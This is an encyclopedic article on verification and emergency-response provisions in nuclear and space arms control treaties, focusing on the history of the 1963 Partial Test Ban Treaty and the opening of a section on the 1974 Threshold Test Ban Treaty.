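# Verification and emergency response in nuclear and space arms control treaties

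## What these treaties check, and what they do in an emergency

Arms control treaties are agreements in which states limit, reduce or give up certain weapons, or certain ways of testing and deploying them. Most of the nuclear and space treaties date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated some with each other and others with much of the world. Because a state can break a treaty in secret, many of them contain rules on verification, which means collecting and assessing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations.

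The same governments also had to plan for emergencies that involve no treaty violation. A reactor may catch fire, a satellite may fall on another country, or a radar operator may mistake a research rocket for an attack. Emergency-response provisions set rules for warning, communication, assistance or compensation in such cases.

### What verification is for

No verification system catches every violation, and negotiators have usually aimed for less than that. In *Constant Vigilance?*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill (2023) give verification three goals: to detect and deter violations in good time, to make cheating harder and more expensive, and to build the parties' confidence in one another.

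"In good time" roughly means early enough to respond to a militarily significant violation and offset the danger. American and Soviet negotiators pursued this goal from the 1970s onward, according to Podvig and Woolf (2019) in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. Paul Nitze, who had advised President Reagan on arms control, applied this standard in 1988 when he told the US Senate that the new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a meaningful force unnoticed.

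How large a violation has to be before it matters depends on the treaty. Podvig and Woolf argue that some US-Soviet limits merely formalized forces the two sides would probably have built anyway, so a small excess would have brought little military gain. A few hidden bombs in a country that has renounced nuclear weapons would be much more serious for its neighbours. Designers of a monitoring system therefore have to compare the smallest violation it can reliably detect, called its detection threshold, with the smallest violation that would do harm. They also have to consider how much time the other parties would have between discovery and harm.

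Verification deters violations because a government that expects inspectors or satellites to find a forbidden missile must weigh the political consequences before building it. It also lets compliant states show that they are keeping their word and clear up false alarms. However, a panel of government experts reporting to the United Nations (2007) warned that some violations may escape detection or be hard to confirm as illicit. The panel was referring to certain types of weapons and to dual-use items, which have both lawful civilian uses and prohibited or military ones.

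### From declaration to judgment

Under a treaty with a full set of procedures, a party first submits a declaration, a formal report of the items, sites or activities that the treaty covers. The party keeps it current through notifications, messages that the treaty requires before or after a specified event, with set contents and often a deadline. Other parties or an international body then monitor the party by comparing its declaration with what their sensors record. If the two do not match, a consultation clause allows a party to ask for an explanation. Inspectors may also check in person. Finally, someone must judge whether the party has complied.

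Few treaties contain all of these steps, and the steps do not always occur in this order. Routine inspections, for example, take place whether or not anyone doubts compliance.

Detecting an event, identifying it and judging whether it broke a treaty are three separate tasks. When a seismic station detects a tremor, analysts must identify it as an earthquake, a mining blast or a nuclear test, which can be much harder than detecting it. Even if they firmly identify it as a nuclear test, whether it broke a rule depends on the treaty. An underground test of 100 kilotons (the force of 100,000 tonnes of TNT) is lawful under a treaty that sets the limit at 150 kilotons, but not under one that bans all nuclear explosions.

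A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows how much the tasks can differ. The United States detected its construction in the early 1980s. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a country's territory, facing outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and also proposed a reading of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. Podvig and Woolf conclude that it was an early-warning radar in a forbidden place, but useless for the nationwide defence the rule was meant to prevent. The United States still pursued the case because the breach cast doubt on Soviet compliance elsewhere, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. Better satellite pictures could not have settled what "periphery" meant or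 how much the breach mattered.

Governments make the final judgment about compliance. Under the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, each side decided for itself whether the other was complying. The treaties set up joint commissions where the two sides could exchange data and work out compromises, but the commissions could not impose a ruling. A party that was still dissatisfied could withdraw as a last resort.

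Treaties with many members often rely on an organisation to check compliance. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear material, staff first try to resolve anomalies. If they can't, the Board of Governors, on which member states sit, decides whether a country is in non-compliance and reports the finding to the United Nations. This arrangement matters most to countries without satellites or large intelligence services of their own. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* observes that these countries must depend on such bodies for their information. The finding on compliance is still a political judgment, according to Azcárate Ortega and colleagues, and the monitoring results are one factor among several.

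### The tools

The least intrusive verification tools are national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismic stations, radars and other remote sensors for monitoring another state. They require no visit or invitation, and the first US-Soviet limits on missiles relied on them entirely. Because they need a clear view, the parties to those treaties promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or impede verification by deliberate concealment.

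Declarations provide information that satellite images cannot, such as the number of warheads inside a missile or the amount of uranium in a store. Their weakness is that the party being checked writes them. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper for a group of government experts, warns that exchanged data may be incomplete, through carelessness or dishonesty, and that other states may struggle to check it independently.

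An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place in the inspected state, under agreed rules. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several forms. Inspectors may attend a planned event, such as the destruction of a missile. They may arrive at a declared base at short notice and count what is there, or stay permanently at a factory gate and record what leaves.

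Short-notice visits work by sampling, so a modest number of them can make lying in a declaration risky. If a party declares fifty sites and gives false figures for five, inspectors who choose ten sites at random have about a 69 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the five. A second random draw of ten the next year raises the overall chance to about 90 per cent if the false figures stay in place.

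The same arithmetic can't be used to find a fifty-first site that the party never declared. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish correctness (whether the declared figures are true) from completeness (whether the party has declared everything). One tool for checking completeness is the challenge inspection, an on-site inspection that one party demands because it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections, but no party had requested one by 2024. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had no challenge inspections.

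In international monitoring, a common body runs the instruments. The organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for explosions and samples the atmosphere for radioactive traces. The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between inspections. Commercial satellite images and other public data now help fill gaps, though their quality and origin vary. All of these methods have blind spots, so the more demanding treaties combine several.

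In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the oversight they provide, and found that nearly 40 per cent provide none. The others range from a right of consultation, through unverified self-reporting, to checks by an independent body with rights of access. The last category seems loose, since its examples include the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which had no inspectors, but this does not affect the share of agreements with no oversight.

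### Three kinds of emergency provision

Verification checks whether a state has breached a treaty. Under an emergency-response provision, an event or threshold triggers a duty to notify, consult, inspect or assist, even if no state has breached the treaty. For example, a state can respect every limit on its weapons and still lose control of a satellite.

Crisis communication helps rivals avoid mistaking a test or a false alarm for an attack. If a missile test looks like an attack, or a warning system fails, a government may have only minutes to decide what is happening. The 1963 hotline gave leaders in Washington and Moscow a secure link for such emergencies. Later agreements tried to prevent the surprise. Since 1988, for instance, the two countries have been required to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine.

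Notice of accidents that may harm others goes to a wider group of countries, such as those downwind of a reactor or under the path of a falling spacecraft. These countries may have no dispute with the state where the accident began, but they need to know what happened, where, and what is heading towards them in time to protect people. The government that holds these facts may be embarrassed by them and tempted to stay silent, which is when a duty to report matters most. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident creates such a duty.

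Other agreements cover assistance and compensation. A second convention of 1986 covers assistance after a nuclear accident or radiological emergency, and the 1972 Liability Convention makes states liable for damage that their space objects cause. Under the 1975 Registration Convention, a country that cannot identify a space object that has damaged it, or that may be hazardous, can ask other states for help identifying it, and those with tracking facilities must respond as far as is feasible. In 1992 the United States promised to help Belarus, which was newly independent and still had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, respond to nuclear emergencies.

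Most of these emergency duties are in companion agreements rather than in the treaties that limit weapons. Governments negotiated these agreements separately, sometimes in a less formal legal form. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2022), a catalogue compiled for the US Congress, records that the United States concluded the hotline agreement without seeking congressional approval. A companion agreement also does not end when the arms treaty does.

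### Timeline, 1959–2026

The years below are when states concluded each agreement or opened it for signature. Most come from the Congressional Research Service's catalogue. RUSI's *New START Expiry* gives the dates when the United States left the two missile treaties.

| Year | Agreement | Content and fate |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Demilitarises Antarctica; opens stations there to inspection |
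| 1963 | Hot Line Agreement | Links Washington and Moscow directly |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on celestial bodies |
| 1968 | Rescue Agreement | Covers aid to astronauts and the return of space objects |
| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bars other states from acquiring nuclear weapons; requires IAEA safeguards |
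| 1971 | Accident Measures Agreement | Aims to prevent accidental US-Soviet nuclear war |
| 1972 | Liability Convention | Covers damage from space objects |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons; has no inspectorate |
| 1972 | Incidents at Sea Agreement | Sets rules for US and Soviet forces on and over the high seas |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Limits missile defences; US withdrew in 2002 |
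| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Caps some US and Soviet offensive nuclear weapons |
| 1974 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Caps underground tests at 150 kilotons; in force from 1990 |
| 1975 | Registration Convention | Requires states to register space objects |
| 1976 | Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Extends the 150-kiloton cap beyond test sites; in force from 1990 |
| 1979 | SALT II | Sets wider limits on long-range forces; never entered into force |
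| 1986 | Early Notification Convention | Requires warning of nuclear accidents that may cross borders |
| 1986 | Nuclear accident assistance convention | Provides a framework for requesting and giving help |
| 1987 | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers Agreement | Creates message centres in Washington and Moscow |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Eliminates ground-launched intermediate-range missiles; US withdrew in 2019 |
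| 1988 | Launch Notification Agreement | Requires 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches |
| 1991 | START I | Cuts long-range nuclear forces; expired in 2009 |
| 1993 | START II | Orders deeper cuts; never entered into force |
| 1993 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons, with inspections; in force from 1997 |
| 1996 | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Bans all nuclear explosions; not in force |
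| 1997 | Model Additional Protocol | Widens the IAEA's access to sites and information |
| 2002 | Moscow Treaty | Cuts US and Russian warheads; has no verification provisions |
| 2010 | New START | Caps long-range forces, with inspections; expired on 5 February 2026 |

No treaty has replaced New START. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered a Russian offer to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. Moscow then said it would stay within those limits as long as the United States did, but its pledge does not include inspections.

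On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), called the announcement useful but far from sufficient. He pointed out that the three countries have been holding formal nuclear talks with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

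## The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty: banning only what could be seen from outside

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also known as the Limited Test Ban Treaty, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963. The text, which the Centre for International Law publishes as *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, has five short articles, none of which mentions inspectors, declarations, monitoring equipment or an international body. The treaty allows underground explosions unless they cause "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state responsible.

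From 1958 to 1963, the three governments negotiated a ban on all tests, including underground ones. They failed largely because they could not agree on how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, or on how many inspections the doubtful cases required. The treaty they signed instead bans tests only where a government could expect to detect another country's explosion with its own instruments from outside that country.

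Fallout had made some kind of ban popular. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US records, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 a 15-megaton American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man. In September 1957 the United States fired a 1.7-kiloton device called RAINIER deep enough under Nevada to contain all its radioactive products, which gave weapons designers a way to test without fallout. Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that RAINIER was also the only underground nuclear explosion seismologists had on record when the talks began.

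### Explosions and earthquakes

President Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to start with the technical question. Their Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with British scientists taking part. The Soviets saw the meeting as a formality before an inevitable treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The experts quickly agreed that tests in the air and the sea could be detected. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and one in the ocean produces sound that travels far through water. A deep underground explosion gives off only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

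They accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at at least some of them. Western experts noted that switching a few wires would reverse the recorded direction, so they would not rely on stations staffed by the country under suspicion.

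The number of stations needed depended on the smallest explosion they had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts, spaced for acoustic detection of atmospheric tests, and thought existing earthquake stations could cover the rest. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, plus ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining 10 per cent, which the Soviets estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100.

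Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's plan but left open who would send the inspectors. The Western governments wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, and the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

The agreement on numbers lasted about four months. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart that new underground tests in Nevada showed the network would reach 90 per cent identification at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a seismologist with the US Air Force, then told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

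These estimates rested on usable seismic data from only two of the eight underground explosions in the new series. The Soviets first refused to discuss the figures because the seismographs were of the wrong type, which was a weak objection, but their later criticisms were better. Fewer than thirty of the stations had the calibration needed to measure magnitude, the standard scale for the size of a seismic signal. The Americans had also averaged in readings from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, where the structure of the Earth makes signals faint. This made the explosions look smaller, which increased the number of earthquakes they could be confused with.

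### Muffling a test

Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised a different problem in early 1959. An explosion packed tightly in rock permanently deforms the rock and sends out strong seismic waves. If the same device explodes in the middle of a large enough cavity, the surrounding rock stays elastic and the seismic waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this technique, called cavity decoupling, could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300.

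A US government panel under Lloyd Berkner was less pessimistic and thought a tenfold cut in apparent yield more likely. Even that would make a 50-kiloton test look like a five-kiloton one. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would invent ways around it. They eventually accepted that Latter's theory was valid but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Small chemical explosions in cavities supported the theory, though the reduction was less than 300-fold.

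Building a cavity to hide a nuclear test would have been difficult. In 1962 American officials planned one for a shot of just 100 tons, expecting it to cost $3.2 million and take a year. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, even though they had no need to keep the work secret. To hide a much larger test, the Soviet government would also have had to excavate and dispose of the material without anyone noticing. Still, the mere possibility of a hidden test strengthened the case for inspections in the negotiations.

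### Three inspections or seven

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts then equated with about 20 kilotons, and allow inspectors to visit 30 per cent of unidentified events. That meant roughly twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union, but the Soviets offered three.

American officials based the number of inspections they wanted, at least at first, on the number of doubtful events and the share that inspectors would have to check to deter cheating. The Soviet Union maintained that national means of detection were sufficient without inspections, and Khrushchev thought more inspections would mean more spying. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, he offered two or three inspections a year "as a political concession", in the words of a US arms control agency history held by the LBJ Library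 (2025).

The United States reduced the number of inspections it asked for over time. Newer records lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and US officials thought 10 to 15 of these would remain unidentified. By late 1962 the United States was asking for eight to ten inspections.

A misunderstanding then made things worse. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter, and the Soviets believed afterward that the United States would accept two to four inspections. Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy on 19 December 1962 to accept the offer. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, and that only two had to be in areas without earthquakes. By the spring of 1963 the Americans were insisting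 on at least seven and the Soviets on no more than three.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, thought geography offered a way out. In a *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner pointed out that 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands, a remote chain north of Japan, and 35 per cent in Kamchatka. The Kuriles had no important military installations, so inspectors would find little there to spy on. He recommended two separate quotas, each running for five years:

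| Area | Five-year quota | Limit in any one year |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Soviet Union | 15 | 4 |
| The Kurile Islands only | 10 | 3 |

The first quota averages three inspections a year, the number Khrushchev offered. In a single year, the United States could carry out four inspections under the first quota and three under the second, for a total of seven, the number Washington wanted. But after three years at that rate, it would have used 12 of the 15 inspections in the first quota and 9 of the 10 in the second, leaving four for the last two years. The five-year total of 25 fell between Khrushchev's 15 and Washington's 35. The yearly limits addressed a Soviet complaint that the Americans might use up all their inspections in one year and then break the treaty.

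Wiesner judged that this plan would deter secret testing about as well as a plain quota of five inspections a year. Rough arithmetic supports him. If 12 events a year remained unidentified and were spread across the country as earthquakes are, four or five would be in the Kuriles and seven or eight elsewhere. If inspectors chose among them at random, two inspections a year in the islands and three elsewhere would give each event about a 40 per cent chance of a visit. Five inspections spread over all 12 events would give nearly the same chance, while Khrushchev's three would give 25 per cent. Real inspectors would do better than chance because they would go first to the events that looked most like explosions.

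A better inspection quota probably could not have saved the comprehensive ban. Wiesner himself admitted that he didn't know whether the Soviet Union wanted one. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American delegation in Moscow that he would no longer permit even a single inspection. He compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon, as Kimball and Boese (2003) relate in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. Richards and Zavales conclude that Congress probably lacked the votes for a comprehensive treaty, however many inspections the negotiators agreed on.

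In August 1962 the Western governments had proposed a narrower treaty that would ban tests in the air, in space and under water, with no control system. Khrushchev announced on 2 July 1963 that he would accept such a ban, which avoided the question of inspections. The negotiators finished the text in ten days.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on four conditions: an extensive underground testing programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviets cheated, and better monitoring. The last two partly made up for the lack of a verification clause, because they would shorten the time between a violation and an American response. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers conducted more than 1,500 underground tests.

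### How wrong the 1959 estimates were

The underground tests gave seismologists the data they had lacked. Romney had told Congress that experts could confuse 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China with a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales later found that the number was approximately zero.

His estimate contained several errors, all of which made monitoring look harder than it was. He assumed that about 20,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4 or more, when the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought that a network like Penney's could reliably detect events only down to about magnitude 4 to 4.5, but sparser networks have since reached 3 to 3.5. He also used a conversion between magnitude and yield that underestimated the seismic signals explosions usually produce.

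The biggest change was a new way to identify explosions. The direction of the first ground movement was a poor guide because background noise often hides it. In the early 1960s, seismologists noticed that underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do when the waves passing through the Earth's interior are of similar strength. Later work showed that 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 and above could be recognised as earthquakes simply because they were too deep or too far out to sea to be explosions. Comparing the two types of wave identified the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, without the 170 control posts. With the posts, it would have been about ten times better than that standard.

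This judgement relies partly on hindsight. In 1959 nobody had shown that surface waves would work, and the Western experts were right to distrust the method they had. Sparse data could also make an explosion look like an earthquake. In 1960 the Soviets had proposed that inspectors could visit an event only if seismologists located it within an area of 200 square kilometres, and never if it seemed deeper than 60 kilometres. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton nuclear explosion called GNOME in New Mexico, about 350 metres down. Seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres, and the area they marked for inspection did not include the real site, so the explosion would have counted as an earthquake under the Soviet rule.

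The episode is a reason not to fix a permanent standard on evidence from a handful of explosions. The American proposal of 1960 was a better approach. It would have started with a threshold that existing instruments could verify, then lowered it as the three countries did seismic research together. The Soviets accepted the idea of joint research, but the two sides never agreed on the inspections.

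Richards and Zavales identify another problem that better data would not have solved. Governments asked scientists how well a network would work, then treated the answer as also settling how much uncertainty was acceptable, which is a political question. An American official who believed that a few secret small tests would matter little could accept a network that Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who led much of the opposition, would have called worthless.

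### Watching from outside

With no inspectors or shared monitoring network, each party had to monitor the others itself. The US Air Force already ran a worldwide detection system that used acoustic, seismic, electromagnetic and radiological sensors. Its aircraft also sampled the air for radioactive debris, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), the United States and Britain secretly agreed in 1964 and 1965 to add British-run stations with American technology, at proposed sites from Fiji to Mauritius. A separate note called for the two allies to consult immediately if they suspected a breach. The treaty itself has no clause for consulting the suspected violator.

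Detecting tests in outer space required new equipment. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later recalled that the military had argued the Soviets might cheat by testing behind the Moon. The United States launched the first two Vela satellites, built to detect nuclear explosions in space, within about a week of the treaty's entry into force. They circled about 60,000 miles (nearly 100,000 kilometres) above the Earth on opposite sides of the planet, with detectors for X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons. *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (Sandia Lab News, 2023) reports that from 1967 new models also carried Earth-facing optical sensors that could detect explosions deep in the atmosphere. The programme launched twelve satellites and ended in 1984.

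In July 1967, two pairs of Vela satellites detected a flash of gamma rays that matched no known weapon, as *A Short History of the First 50 Years* (2024) describes. The flash was one of the first gamma-ray bursts observed, a natural event from deep space.

The optical sensors, called bhangmeters, were designed to detect the double flash of a nuclear explosion in the air. The fireball first brightens as it grows. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and hides the hotter interior, so the light fades. As the shock front cools, it becomes transparent again and the interior shines through. This second flash lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and contains 99 per cent of the energy.

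### The flash of 22 September 1979

Shortly before 01:00 UTC on 22 September 1979, both bhangmeters on the ageing satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. In October, a panel of scientists working for the CIA concluded that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

Little other evidence supported this. Two other working Velas detected nothing, although cloud or their positions could explain that. Air Force aircraft found no debris, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rainwater proved to be a false alarm. The White House appointed a second panel under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to consider whether the satellite had malfunctioned or detected something natural.

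Ruina's panel concentrated on a mismatch between the satellite's two bhangmeters. One was more sensitive than the other, but their readings had kept a consistent relationship in earlier nuclear tests. On 22 September the readings kept that relationship during the first flash but not the second, which suggested a light source close to the satellite. The panel reported in May 1980 that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

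Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, find two weaknesses in this argument. First, the panel compared the flash with 12 confirmed explosions, but it had cut off each comparison curve at the point where the two sensors' readings usually began to diverge. The readings also diverged in a French test in 1974, though later in the flash. Second, the satellite's shape would have carried most of the debris from a collision away from the sensors' field of view. They attribute the flash to a nuclear explosion recorded by a worn-out satellite.

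A companion article by De Geer and Wright (2018), also called *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, adds evidence from other sensors. Australian sheep had iodine-131, a short-lived fission product, in their thyroids, and De Geer and Wright show that the sheep could have grazed under the path of a fallout plume. Underwater microphones also recorded sounds that a US Navy laboratory traced to the area around the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. The laboratory's report is not public, so this evidence relies on letters and other documents that describe it. The later work makes a nuclear test the more likely explanation but does not prove that one took place.

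It also does not show whose test it was. President Carter wrote in his diary on the day of the flash that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing." Five months later he noted a growing belief among his scientists that Israel had done it. Israel and South Africa were both parties to the treaty.

Washington also had strong reasons not to find out. Burr and Cohen (2016) explain in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* that a finding against Israel could have wrecked the Egyptian-Israeli peace treaty, which Carter had brokered six months earlier, and would have raised the question of sanctions. A senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency called the Ruina report a "whitewash, due to political considerations." Burr and Cohen think the event was a nuclear test. Richard Garwin, a physicist on the panel, first put the odds at two to one in favour of a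 nuclear explosion but then signed the report that found one unlikely, and nobody has established why he changed his mind.

The American government owned the satellite, held most of the data and chose the people who assessed it. The treaty gave the other parties no right to see the evidence and no organisation to take it to. The question was still open when Hanks (2026) returned to it in *The Vela Incident*. Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel's nuclear weapons program* (2026) reports that neither the United States nor Israel has formally acknowledged that Israel has nuclear weapons.

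### Leaks across borders

Most disputes under the treaty concerned explosions that both sides knew about. American drafters had added the clause on radioactive debris to stop a country from covering a surface explosion with a little earth and calling it an underground test. But even a deeply buried test may leak, or "vent", through cracks in the rock, and the clause sets no minimum amount, so under a literal reading any trace of debris that crosses a border is a violation.

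The negotiators never discussed what "radioactive debris" meant. The Soviet Union later took it to mean only particles, while the United States included gases, which are far harder to contain. It is hard to say how often this difference mattered, because the best statistics cover leaks beyond the test site rather than across the border. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that 105 of 723 American underground tests between 1961 and 1992 had containment failures, and that radioactivity from about half of all Soviet tests was measurable off-site.

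The first serious case came on 15 January 1965, when the Soviet Union set off an underground explosion at its Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. American sensors in the Far East collected debris from it. Four days later the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1965) announced the leak, said the amount of debris was too small to cause measurable exposure, and disclosed that the State Department had asked Moscow for information. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that no debris had crossed the border.

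American officials disagreed about whether the test violated the treaty. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission saw no violation, while officials at the CIA and the State Department did. At a closed briefing recorded in the CIA's *DCI Briefing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1965), Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called the test a deliberate violation. Secretary of State Dean Rusk had already allowed that the Soviets might simply have misjudged the yield or the depth.

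American underground tests also leaked. In January 1964 a British member of parliament told the House of Commons that 10 of 51 recent American tests had leaked, according to Hansard (1964), the record of its debates. The worst American case was Baneberry, on 18 December 1970. The explosion opened a fissure 315 feet (96 metres) long in the Nevada desert and sent up a cloud 8,000 feet high. The warning reached workers at a nearby camp too late, and 86 people needed decontamination. Canada detected radioactive particles, and its diplomats told Washington that Baneberry was the probable source, but they made no formal protest. The United States stopped underground testing for six months to improve its containment methods.

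When Dobrynin raised Baneberry at the State Department in January 1971, an American official handed him a note about leaks from two Soviet tests in December 1970. Such exchanges had become routine, and both governments kept them private. Dobrynin had asked the Americans in 1967 to stop mentioning such incidents because others could exploit them to undermine the treaty. In December 1971, a State Department official told a British diplomat that the "existing gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents" benefited both countries. The agreement may never have been explicit. The United States kept protesting in private, both to have a record to show Congress and to push the Soviets to contain their tests better.

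The protests grew sharper over the years but had little effect. The State Department's *Telegram 57208 From the Department of State* shows that in March 1974 an American official called the leaks from two Soviet tests "most regrettable" and said that Washington would welcome any information about them. In 1975, the Soviets replied that they were taking measures to comply, and the Americans answered that they expected those measures to succeed. In a later note that year, the Americans described three more leaks as "inconsistent with the terms" of the treaty and counted 19 earlier Soviet explosions that they had complained about (*Telegram 301860 From the Department of State*, State Department).

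The US government did not publicly acknowledge these protests until May 1986. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, after a moratorium that the United States had declined to join, and the United States promptly accused it of contaminating the air beyond its borders. The Soviets denied this and lodged their own formal protest over American tests in February and March, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Tests Released Radioactive Isotopes, Soviets Say*.

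Keeping quiet probably helped the treaty survive, since neither government gained much militarily from a leak and both wanted to go on testing. People downwind bore the consequences. The treaty does not require a state to notify anyone when a test vents, so Canada had to learn about the particles from its own instruments. A duty to report would have been awkward for both superpowers, because reporting a leak would have meant admitting that debris might have crossed a border.

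The treaty has no body to settle what "debris" means, and an American proposal in 1967 to reconcile the two readings apparently failed. Governments also judged their own compliance. In 1972 the Pentagon wanted to collect data on weapons effects from French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. The treaty forbids participation in such tests even when another country carries them out, and State Department officials objected that collecting the data came close to "participation". Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, overruled them.

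Article IV allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice to the other parties if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Three months is short notice, but it is much longer than the warning given under the moratorium before the treaty, when the Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume testing and did so two days later. The Americans wanted to be able to withdraw if another country's tests threatened their security, and they obtained the clause in Moscow by giving up a provision that would have allowed peaceful nuclear explosions. None of the three original parties withdrew, although China and France never signed and tested in the atmosphere until 1980 and 1974 respectively.

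## The Threshold Test Ban Treaty: measuring the size of an explosion

The 1963 treaty allowed the superpowers to test weapons of any size underground, provided no debris crossed a border. On 3 July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground weapon tests with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

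By then, seismic stations around the world could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion and tell it from an earthquake, but measuring its yield was harder. To judge compliance, a government had to decide whether an explosion thousands of kilometres away had released 150 kilotons or 200. American officials and scientists argued about how well anyone could do that until 1990, when the treaty entered into force.

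### Why 150 kilotons

Verification had little to do with the choice of a 150-kiloton limit. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing below 150, and he raised the American proposal to match. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, point out that stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. They think Washington chose the highest because it interfered least with American weapons work. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya.

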